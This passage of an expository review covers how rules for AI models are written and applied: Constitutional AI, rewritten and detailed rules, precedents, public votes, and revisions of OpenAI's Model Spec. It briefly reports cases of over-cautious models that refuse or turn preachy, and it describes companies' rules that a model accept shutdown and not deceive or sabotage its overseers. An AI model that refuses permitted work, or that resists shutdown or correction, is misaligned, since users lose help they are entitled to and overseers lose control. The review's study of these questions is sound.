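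The team also wrote twelve interpretive strategies based on methods that American judges use to read statutes. The narrow strategy keeps to the text, for instance, and the broad one looks to its purpose. By giving one model the same rule with each strategy in turn, they could simulate twelve reasonable readers. They measured the spread of the verdicts by entropy. If a share p of the readers says that an answer complies,

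entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when all twelve agree, 0.41 when one dissents and 1 when they split six to six. For the five rules with the widest spread, entropy averaged between 0.27 and 0.41 over 5,000 conversations.

One remedy was to tell all the judges to use the same strategy, as a legal system might require its courts to do. The researchers tried this with the five different models and the five rules that divided them most. Naming a strategy usually brought the models' judgments closer together. Nearly any strategy helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

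The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. A language model saw conversations that had divided the twelve simulated readers and proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept the one that left the least disagreement. They repeated this until further rounds stopped helping. In another version, they trained the rewriting model with a reward for agreement among the readers and a penalty for changing too much of the text. The best rewrites nearly eliminated the disagreement:

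| Original rule, shortened | Rewritten rule, shortened | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy and property | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
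| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Seven people checked the rewrites, and for these five the majority saw no substantial change of meaning. But the first rewrite turns a duty to oppose torture into a duty not to support it. A recipe for tomato soup clearly doesn't support torture, but readers could disagree about whether it opposes torture. Most conversations with an assistant also have nothing to do with torture, so the rewrite may have produced agreement largely by requiring less of the assistant.

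Under the last two rewrites, all twelve readers might agree that a soup recipe breaks the rule, because it doesn't prioritise reducing global risks. Entropy would then be zero, but the rule would be useless for training. He et al. acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that a rewritten rule still does what its author intended.

It is also uncertain whether the rewrites would help different models agree, because one model played all twelve readers. Results for the equality rule suggest that they might not. The five models disagreed on that rule in more than 85% of conversations, but it was among the rules where changing the single model's strategy made the least difference, with an entropy of at most 0.029. The twelve strategies therefore didn't capture whatever divided the five models on that rule.

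### Definitions that run to hundreds of lines

In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) of Cisco instead made the text much longer. They wrote a separate document for each category of harmful conversation, with required elements, decision steps, rulings on borderline cases and worked examples. The harassment document has over 300 lines. Language models from different companies use the document to label conversations, and when their labels differ, an AI system finds the ambiguous passage and drafts a correction for a person to approve.

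The detailed documents reduced disagreement between models. The largest improvement was for harassment. With a one-paragraph definition, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about the user's intent in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations, but with the full document they disagreed in only 0.4. The improvement was smaller for hateful content, where disagreement between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus fell from 2.5 to 1.7 per 1,000.

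Some of the improvement may come from the models flagging fewer conversations. Harassment is rare, and the full documents exclude many cases that the paragraphs don't, such as insults in fiction with no real target. Two judges who each flag one conversation in 1,000 can disagree about at most two in 1,000. The sample contained as few as 16 conversations that counted as harassment under the full document. A measure that corrects for chance agreement, such as kappa, would better show whether the models agreed on which conversations were harassment.

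Berlin and Swanda also compared three people with three models reading the same documents. The table shows how often each trio failed to agree unanimously about the user's intent, per 1,000 conversations, in a set of 392 from a safety benchmark:

| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| **Harassment** | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| **Non-violent crime** | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| **Hate speech** | 23.0 | 13.5 |

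The paper argues that people can't keep so many rules in mind and fall back on intuition. It examines the 91 cases in which most annotators gave a different answer from most models. Annotators often reacted to alarming words, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without going through the decision steps. They also put a conversation in one category and then ignored others that applied. The models considered each category separately, so part of their advantage may come from having an easier task. Giving people one category at a time would test this.

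Röttger and colleagues' annotators applied detailed guidelines consistently, but they had only one category to judge. The most detailed rules may suit machines better than people. Kaplow's cost analysis also supports detailed rules for a system that handles millions of requests. People would write and correct the rules, and models would apply them, as Berlin and Swanda propose.

### Agreement under a partisan rule

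As with the sentencing guidelines, high agreement may only mean that people are obeying whoever wrote the rule. Suppose that the ten party supporters receive written instructions for ordinary campaign messages and follow them exactly:

| Instructions | Pairs of raters who agree | Raters whose verdict changes when the parties are swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Choose whichever answer you prefer | 47% | 10 of 10 |
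| Help party A and turn party B away | 100% | 10 of 10 |
| Help any party that asks | 100% | 0 of 10 |

A 6–4 split leaves 21 of the 45 possible pairs in agreement. Agreement is perfect under both the partisan rule and the fair one, so a developer can't use it to work out which rule the raters have. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that guidelines like theirs encode one chosen belief, and that choosing it can leave out minority views if the people who hold them take no part. The 94% agreement in their experiment doesn't show that the annotators thought the guidelines were right.

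Obedience is still useful if the rule is fair, because it stops raters from bringing their loyalties back into their verdicts. Testing this would require comparing raters from different sides as they apply the same rule, ideally to matched requests like the two about the hospital. Röttger and colleagues came close, putting ten men and ten women in each group because they expected the sexes to disagree about hateful posts, but they report agreement only for each group as a whole. Separate results could have shown whether the guidelines brought men's and women's verdicts closer together, which would be evidence of more impartial application.

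Röttger and colleagues cite studies by Maarten Sap and others in which annotators who weren't Black were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Instructions aimed at this bias reduced it but didn't remove it. Well-chosen instructions can therefore make raters fairer as well as more obedient, at least when whoever writes them knows which bias to look for.

### Principles that need interpreting

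Would a long enough rule book leave raters with nothing to decide? Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that it wouldn't, drawing on hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A general principle leaves open which facts of a case matter, how broadly to read it and how much it weighs against other principles.
2. Someone has to settle these points before the principle gives a verdict.
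3. Nobody reads a text as a blank slate, so the answers depend partly on the reader's background and on the context.
4. A label records only which answer won. People who look at the data later can't tell how the annotator settled these points.

A dataset can therefore appear to follow a list of principles even when the annotators made many of the important decisions themselves. Razeghi relies on Buyl and colleagues for evidence that this happens often.

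Berlin and Swanda's results support the argument even for very detailed rules. Their three strongest models still had 191 disagreements under the full documents, and most of those they sampled were truly ambiguous. The models cited different but real provisions of the same document, and a person could decide between them only by bringing in a view of how suspicious to be of the user. Berlin and Swanda had tried to fix this by stating a level of caution, such as "high" or "moderate", but the models interpreted the level differently.

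Interpretation doesn't have to produce disagreement. Röttger and colleagues' annotators all had to interpret their guidelines, and they agreed 94% of the time on posts picked for being difficult. Razeghi's argument shows that some judgement always remains, but it doesn't show how much, and the amount clearly depends on how the rules are written. A developer can accept the argument and still have good reason to write better rules.

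Razeghi recommends recording why one principle prevailed over another, as judges do in written opinions, so that others can review the decision. The recorded reasons may not be the real ones. Holyoak and Simon's participants, for instance, changed their view of a general legal question to suit the party they favoured. But written reasons would still help reviewers identify some partisans. If a rater excused A's hospital message because "all campaigns exaggerate" but rejected B's as "misleading", reviewers could see a double standard that they would miss if they saw only the two votes.

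Razeghi also points out that comparing two prepared answers misses some of the ways a model applies a principle. For example, the model might ask what the user means when neither prepared answer does. If 30% of the probability in a model's own distribution of answers would have to move to match the prepared ones, its failure rate in use can differ from its failure rate in the test by up to 30 percentage points. Even perfect agreement among raters about the prepared answers can't reduce that gap.

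### Deciding by precedent

Raters could also consult past decisions on similar cases. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested this with 35 members of three Reddit communities and 60 crowd workers from two groups. The Reddit members decided which comments to remove, and the crowd workers rated how toxic posts were. For each new case, software found the 15 past cases with the most similar text. The rater marked which of them were good precedents, and the past decisions on those cases determined the result. For comparison, other raters used the existing written guidelines and made their own decisions.

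The researchers counted a decision as accurate if it matched the one on record for that community or group. In four of the five groups, people were 16 to 23 percentage points more accurate with precedents than with guidelines. With language models in place of the annotators, the gain was 21 to 33 points. The exception was the AmItheAsshole community, where the difference was not statistically significant. Chen and Zhang suggest that its moderators tolerate ambiguous comments, which leaves less for precedents to clarify.

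In those four groups, precedents helped only when they were binding. After marking the precedents, the same annotators also gave their own decision, which didn't have to follow them. These free decisions were no more accurate than decisions made with guidelines. The annotators could apparently recognise a relevant case but didn't reliably follow it. In AmItheAsshole, by contrast, free decisions were 20 points more accurate than decisions made with guidelines.

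The comparison with rules is less fair than it looks because annotators with precedents had to accept the result, while annotators with guidelines could decide as they liked. The guidelines were also the communities' existing ones, not documents of several hundred lines. And the precedents came from the same records as the correct answers, so they reflected habits that no guideline mentioned, which is an advantage if the aim is to reproduce a community's decisions.

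This is a disadvantage if the past decisions were biased. Suppose past raters usually helped party A and refused party B. A new request from A will resemble A's old requests more than B's, so the software will retrieve cases in which raters helped, while for a new request from B it will retrieve refusals. An annotator who honestly picks the closest precedents will repeat the old bias, much as courts that follow precedent repeat earlier mistakes.

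Chen and Zhang see rules and precedents as complementary, since communities often use particular cases both to write their rules and to argue about what the rules mean. In the campaign example, a developer could remove the party names before searching for similar cases. The search for a request from A would then also return decisions about B, and the annotator would see that past raters had treated the two parties differently. The annotator couldn't tell from the precedents alone which treatment was right, but a rule that the assistant should help any party that asks would settle it.

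## Constitutions written for AI systems

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in 2022, a language model applies written principles in place of human raters. People still have to supply the principles. Some developers ask people what an assistant should do in general, while others infer principles from people's judgments of particular answers.

### How a principle becomes training data

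As Bai, Kadavath and colleagues describe it in *Constitutional AI* (2022), the process starts with a model that is helpful but will assist with almost anything. In the first stage, the model corrects its own answers:

1. The model answers a request meant to provoke bad behaviour, such as one for help with getting into a neighbour's wifi.
2. It then criticises its answer against a principle, for instance by looking for anything harmful, unethical or illegal.
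3. It rewrites the answer in the light of the criticism.
4. It repeats the last two steps with other principles, drawn at random, until it has made four revisions.
5. The researchers train another copy of the model, one that so far only continues text, on the revised answers.

In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each request. An AI judge reads both answers and one randomly drawn principle, and gives each answer a probability of being the better one. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on 182,831 of these AI judgements about harm and 135,296 human judgements about helpfulness. After that, training works as it does with human raters.

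The judge's probability sets the gap in scores, just as the share of human raters who prefer an answer does. A judge that reasoned step by step was almost always certain, and models trained on its verdicts gave extreme answers. The researchers got the best results by keeping every probability between 40% and 60%. With that limit, a completely certain judge produces a gap of about 0.41, the same as a 6–4 vote in the campaign example.

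Drawing principles at random also settles conflicts between them in a way that nobody chose. Suppose that 12 of 16 principles favour one kind of answer, 4 favour another, and the judge is certain each time, but its labels are limited to between 40% and 60%. Over many similar pairs, the average label is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%, a gap of only 0.20 in log-odds. Each entry in the list has equal weight, so a principle that appears twice counts twice.

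Crowd workers judged the resulting models less harmful than similarly helpful models trained on human feedback. The workers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which favored a method designed to avoid evasion. With too much training, the models became preachy and added stock phrases telling users they were valued.

It is less clear how much the exact principles mattered. The model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but its revisions were still generally less harmful. Using more principles didn't improve harmlessness scores. Some of the benefit may have come from a general push towards caution. *C3AI* (2025) describes work by Kundu and colleagues in which a few broad principles about the good of humanity produced fairly harmless assistants, but specific principles gave finer control.

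The judge also still works case by case when it applies a general principle. Suppose the principle is to choose the less biased answer, and a volunteer for party A asks for a campaign message. Campaign messages are biased on purpose, so the judge may choose a refusal. The next day it may choose an answer that helps party B, because it never sees the two requests together.

### Four sources of principles

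Developers and researchers have mostly used four methods to get principles, and none of them hides people's own position:

| Method | What people judge | Who produces the text |
|---|---|---|
| **Drafting by the developer** | Rules | The company's staff |
| **Public vote** | Rules | Members of the public, with editing by researchers |
| **Extraction** | Cases, sometimes with reasons or general statements added | A language model |
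| **Public input on an existing text** | Cases | Researchers and a language model, with the company's approval |

The first two methods belong in the "rule, position known" cell of the table from the campaign example. Extraction and public input start in the "single case, position known" cell, and someone else then turns the verdicts into rules.

The 16 principles in the original experiment came from the developer. Bai and colleagues said they had chosen them in a fairly ad hoc way for research and that a larger group of stakeholders should redevelop them. They also argued that every developer ends up choosing principles, even if these remain hidden in the training data. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes the same point as Weidinger and colleagues, that the public can debate written principles more easily.

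Developers now write much longer documents and don't rely on a single training method. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024, contains hard rules that no user can override and defaults that users can change. It also gives examples of difficult cases. If someone wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the assistant should write one without demanding an ethical justification. OpenAI says the document's main audience is people, not the model, and that dozens of its employees have contributed text.

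People who draft rules for their own company know their position, which a veil of ignorance would hide from them. One of the three goals that OpenAI sets out at the start of the Model Spec is to keep its licence to operate. That may be a sensible goal, but people behind the veil could not choose it to protect their employer, because they would not know that they worked for OpenAI.

### Rules chosen by public vote

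In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the experiment. (This is a different Huang from the one who studied veil-of-ignorance reasoning.)

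The researchers report 1,002 participants, although the two groups they later sorted them into add up to 1,094. The sample was representative of American adults by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people with no familiarity with generative AI. Participants voted on short statements about how the AI should behave, and could add their own after voting on 30. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. After they removed duplicates, nonsense and demands that this kind of training couldn't meet, 275 statements remained. Participants cast 38,252 votes.

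Software divided the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' levels of support:

score = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2)

The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The minimum score was therefore about 0.72, which a statement reaches with 85% support in each group. A statement supported by everyone in the larger group and 70% of the smaller group has about 89% support overall, but it scores only 0.70 and fails. A statement with 87% support in both groups is less popular overall but scores 0.76 and passes.

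*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule, but the formula gives some protection to a minority large enough to form its own group. In the campaign example, "help party A and turn party B away" would win an ordinary vote by 6 to 4. If the software put the supporters of each party in separate groups, the score would be 1 × 0, and the rule would fail. The method therefore partly meets Buchanan and Tullock's condition that nobody can impose a rule alone. But A's supporters would be as partisan as before, and the method would not protect a minority scattered across both groups.

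After choosing the statements, the researchers merged similar ones and turned them into instructions for the AI judge. For example, "AI should be respectful" became an instruction to choose the most respectful response. This changes the meaning slightly, because the more respectful of two responses may still be rude.

About half of the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public emphasised objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities more than Anthropic did. Its constitution also described good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour.

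Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for the other) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model was less biased in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. It matched the survey answers of every American political group less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.

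The lower bias scores are encouraging, but they don't show that writing rules made the voters impartial. Both models were given lists of rules, so the experiment doesn't compare rules with case-by-case judgements. The questions in the stereotype test lack the information needed to answer them, so a model that is reluctant to take sides should do well. The study also didn't directly measure whether either model followed its constitution.

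The participants knew their own age, income and politics when they voted. The researchers grouped them by how they voted, not by these characteristics, so the groups don't show whether, for example, richer and poorer people wanted different rules. Comparing the votes of richer and poorer participants would be a simple version of the test that Paulo and Pölzler proposed for the veil of ignorance.

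Participants agreed on most statements. On an index that runs from 0 for unanimity to 1 for an even split, the median statement scored 0.25, compared with 0.8 for the 6–4 campaign vote. Some of this agreement probably comes from broad wording, since few people would object to a general principle such as respect. The researchers left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

Asking the public to settle the conflicts would bring up an old problem in the theory of voting. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies it to raters who rank a model's outputs, but it applies equally to people who rank rules. Suppose that voters rank three rules for campaign messages, in the proportions that Mishra uses for three outputs:

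| Share of voters | Favourite | Next | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| **30%** | Help every party | Help no party | Help only parties with seats |
| **45%** | Help no party | Help only parties with seats | Help every party |
| **25%** | Help only parties with seats | Help every party | Help no party |

Helping every party beats helping none by 55% to 45%, and helping none beats helping only parties with seats by 75% to 25%. But helping only parties with seats beats helping every party by 70% to 30%. Each rule loses to another, so the winner depends on how the developer runs the vote. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Mishra concludes that developers should disclose their voting rules. Disclosure would help outsiders notice if a developer had picked a method to get the result it wanted.

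### Principles extracted from choices

Inverse Constitutional AI, which Findeis and colleagues published in 2025, reverses the process by deriving principles from people's choices between answers. A language model generates principles that could explain the choices, and the method keeps those that best predict them. People judge only individual cases and may never see the resulting principles.

For the ten party supporters, a good extraction would produce the rule "help party A and decline to help party B". The developer could then easily see the bias, though the supporters would be no fairer.

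Many principles can explain an annotator's choice, so a model may infer the wrong one. *Beyond Preferences*, by Bell and colleagues at Duke University, gives the example of a user who complains of having a "flurk" in their "glooben". Two replies ask what this means, and the annotator preferred the longer one. The annotator wrote that the shorter reply seemed snarky and dismissive, but a model might conclude from the choice that people like detail.

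Bell and colleagues therefore developed Grounded Constitutional AI, which draws half of its principles from annotators' written reasons and half from people's general statements about how AI should behave. For each source, a language model turns the text into short principles, and software groups similar ones so that the model can summarise each group. The principles that come from reasons also get a score for how well they predict people's choices:

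score = correct predictions / (relevant comparisons + 9)

Adding 9 to the denominator stops a principle from ranking high on very little evidence. A principle that is relevant to three comparisons and right about all of them scores 3/12, or 0.25. One that is right about 150 of 200 scores 150/209, or 0.72.

To judge the results, the team put together nine criteria from legal theory, political philosophy and work on constitutional design:

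| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| **Moral grounding** | The principle rests on serious ethical thinking |
| **Fairness** | It treats everyone affected equally and without bias |
| **Consensus** | A diverse community could reasonably accept the constitution |
| **Generality** | The principle applies across many contexts |
| **Clarity** | People can tell what it means |
| **Coherence** | The constitution's principles don't contradict one another |
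| **Feasibility** | An AI system can act on the principle in practice |
| **Constancy** | It stays relevant as time passes |
| **Faithfulness** | It is hard to twist against its original purpose |

Generality and fairness are separate criteria here, so the incumbent rule from the campaign example could pass one and fail the other. Constancy is also different from stability in people's judgements, because a principle can remain relevant for decades while the people applying it keep changing their minds.

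In a survey of 51 people, 41 preferred the grounded constitution for their own use and 10 preferred one made by Inverse Constitutional AI. For governing AI in the United States, the split was 40 to 10, with one tie. Respondents also favored the grounded constitution on moral grounding, by 43 to 2, and on consensus, by 25 to 10 with 16 ties.

But when another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, the advantage disappeared. Average ratings for generality, clarity and constancy didn't differ significantly. On fairness, the principles from Inverse Constitutional AI scored higher, 4.33 to 4.08 on a five-point scale. Those principles were mostly about style, such as answering the question directly, and are unlikely to be unfair to anyone. People seem to have preferred the grounded constitution as a whole because it covered subjects that the other left out, such as false information and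 bias.

Fairness came up in 11.5% of the general statements but in only 0.7% of the reasons for particular choices. For safety, the figures were 10.7% and 2.5%. Asking people about rules may therefore remind them of fairness in a way that showing them a single pair of answers doesn't. However, the statements and the reasons came from different people in different projects. The annotators were also comparing answers from models that already behaved reasonably well, so they had little unfairness to complain about. Mentioning fairness also doesn't show that a person's judgments are fair.

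Bell and colleagues trained a small model on each constitution. The two models performed almost identically on tests of knowledge and social bias. The researchers also read the models' replies to 100 provocative requests, and found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of replies from the grounded model and 37% from the other. The grounded constitution had both written reasons and general statements behind it, and the other had neither, so the experiment can't show whether the reasons or the statements made the difference. The team regards its constitutions as candidates that people should discuss and ratify before anyone uses them.

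### Public judgements that amend an existing text

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the public's views with the company's existing constitution, the Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranking four possible answers to each request and explaining their ranking. They didn't review the Model Spec itself, so they were judging cases rather than rules.

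A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time, and most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. The figure is hard to interpret because the model's earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how it read the document. Some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from what the Model Spec says.

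OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into amendments. In one, a language model proposed changes and tested whether they brought its own rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether people's written explanations supported those changes. The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed, such as people's concern about indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether they agreed with the final proposals.

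OpenAI adopted only some of the changes. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists tailored political content and erotica as two things participants wanted to allow and OpenAI did not. OpenAI explains that people gave their preferences on specific requests without necessarily considering wider effects, such as mass political persuasion.

The strongest practical reason for asking about rules is that an act that does little harm once can do much more when a rule allows it at scale. A rater may reasonably approve one targeted message to undecided voters, but a rule that allows such messages lets a campaign send millions of them. The participants might have answered differently if asked about the rule, or they might have approved it anyway. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had earlier run pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules as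 well as model behaviour. Asking the same people about both would show where their verdicts and their rules conflict, and they could then say which should take priority. The participants in WeBuildAI made a similar choice.

### Judgement, rules and human control

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 generally favours good judgement over strict rules. It acknowledges that rules are predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder for a manipulative user to get round. But rules don't anticipate every situation, and a model that follows them rigidly can do harm where they no longer serve their purpose.

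Anthropic also worries that training a model to follow a rule may teach it unintended lessons. If developers train it to always recommend professional help when someone talks about their feelings, even when this isn't in the person's interest, the model might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person, and act that way in other situations. The constitution still includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as on helping to make biological weapons, because a mistake there could be catastrophic.

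OpenAI puts more weight on explicit rules. It accepts that a capable model can work out some good behaviour for itself, but argues that intelligence doesn't settle which values should prevail when they conflict. If the only instruction is to be helpful and safe, the model makes all the difficult decisions and people have nothing specific to debate. A model also rarely knows a user's full situation, and a written policy makes its behaviour more consistent when it has to guess.

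The disagreement resembles the one about rules and standards in law, and it is partly one of degree. OpenAI says that explicit rules won't cover everything important about a model's behaviour. Outsiders can easily check a rule on impartiality by swapping the political party named in a request and comparing the responses. If a model that uses its judgement treats the two requests differently, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether it has a good reason or is biased.

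Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* in THE Journal, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued the following month that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop the model.

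Anthropic also puts human oversight first for now, even above the model's own ethical views. It reasons that training is imperfect and could give a model bad values without anyone noticing, including the model. The model may still refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, provided it doesn't lie to its overseers or sabotage their work. The two companies therefore agree that people must be able to stop a model, and differ more over how much it should otherwise decide for itself.

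Human control provides a way to correct a bad rule, but this is only useful if somebody with the power to change the rule wants to. It doesn't make a system impartial, because an obedient model will also carry out partisan instructions.

### How often the documents change

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec at least five times since May 2024. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes the first of these revisions, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* cover the others:

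| Revision | Main changes |
|---|---|
| **February 2025** | Stronger commitments to customisation, transparency and intellectual freedom, after outside feedback and further research |
| **September 2025** | Principles for agents that act in the world, a new top level of authority, and changes based on public input |
| **October 2025** | Guidance on users who show signs of delusion or mania, and on emotional reliance on the assistant |
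| **December 2025** | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| **August 2026** | Clearer guidance on teenagers' relationships with the assistant and on false premises, and removal of advice meant for older models |

That is an average of one revision every five or six months. Most revisions extended the document to new abilities, new users or newly noticed dangers, and few reversed an earlier decision. The text is therefore less stable than the behaviour it requires. Applying the old and new versions to the same requests and counting how many verdicts change would be a better measure of stability. OpenAI has published a set of test scenarios for the Model Spec that could be used for this.

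Frequent revision weakens Buchanan and Tullock's argument, which depends on rules lasting. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour no more than about three months ahead. A document revised every five or six months would go through eight or nine versions in a four-year electoral term, so its drafters would usually know who will govern while their version is in force. A developer could protect a few principles, such as equal treatment of political parties, by making them much harder to amend than the rest.

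But a document that never changes has costs too. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model what happens when people rely on personal assistants that are slow to notice changes in their users' values. Each assistant pulls its user back towards an outdated picture of what the user cares about. If social influence and random variation are left out and conditions change at a steady speed v, their equations imply that people's values settle at a fixed distance behind the values that would suit those conditions:

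distance = (v/w) × (1 + α/λ)

In this model, w is how quickly people learn from experience, α is how strongly the assistant influences them, and λ is how quickly it updates its picture of them. With v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, people without an assistant lag by 0.1. An assistant with α = 0.2 and λ = 0.1 triples the lag to 0.3, and raising λ to 0.4 reduces it to 0.15. If the assistant never updates, the lag keeps growing.

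Tomašev and colleagues call this danger value lock-in. Their model describes assistants that adapt to individuals, whereas a constitution applies to everyone. The model also assumes that some set of values suits the conditions best, which people who disagree about politics may not accept. Still, a principle could pass every test of stability because the system trained on it had discouraged people from changing their minds.

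### Principles that grow out of decided cases

OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a written constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs something like case law to fill it in. Some researchers would give the cases a larger role from the beginning.

In *Case Repositories*, Feng and colleagues (2023) propose building a collection of cases that people have already judged. They would gather real questions that people might ask an AI system in some field, and ask experts in that field which features of a question matter. A language model would then vary those features to create new cases, which members of the public would judge and improve. The decisions could serve as precedents for a model or as material for public debate.

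For campaign messages, the features might include which party is asking, whether the claims are true and who will receive the message. Varying them systematically would partly answer Schauer's complaint that lawmakers generalise from whichever case comes up. The collection would also contain matching requests from parties A and B, so a partisan pattern in people's verdicts would be easy to find. But people would still be judging single cases and would know which party they support.

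Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, draws on legal positivism, the view that what counts as law depends on social facts, such as what a legislature has enacted, and not on whether it is morally right. In his account, a democratic authority issues general rules, which gain a definite meaning as people apply them to successive cases. People can agree on what a rule requires in practice while still disagreeing about the values behind it. He suggests that developers use AI to generate cases that would give content to the rules people choose in public processes.

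In the campaign example, the public might first vote to "treat political parties fairly" and then decide whether fairness allows the exaggerated message about the hospital. If people judge a version with the party names removed, party A's supporters can't simply excuse their own side. The assistant would then have to follow the decision whichever party asks for such a message. The procedure still depends on who selects the cases, because a developer that submitted only exaggerations by party B would get precedents only about B.
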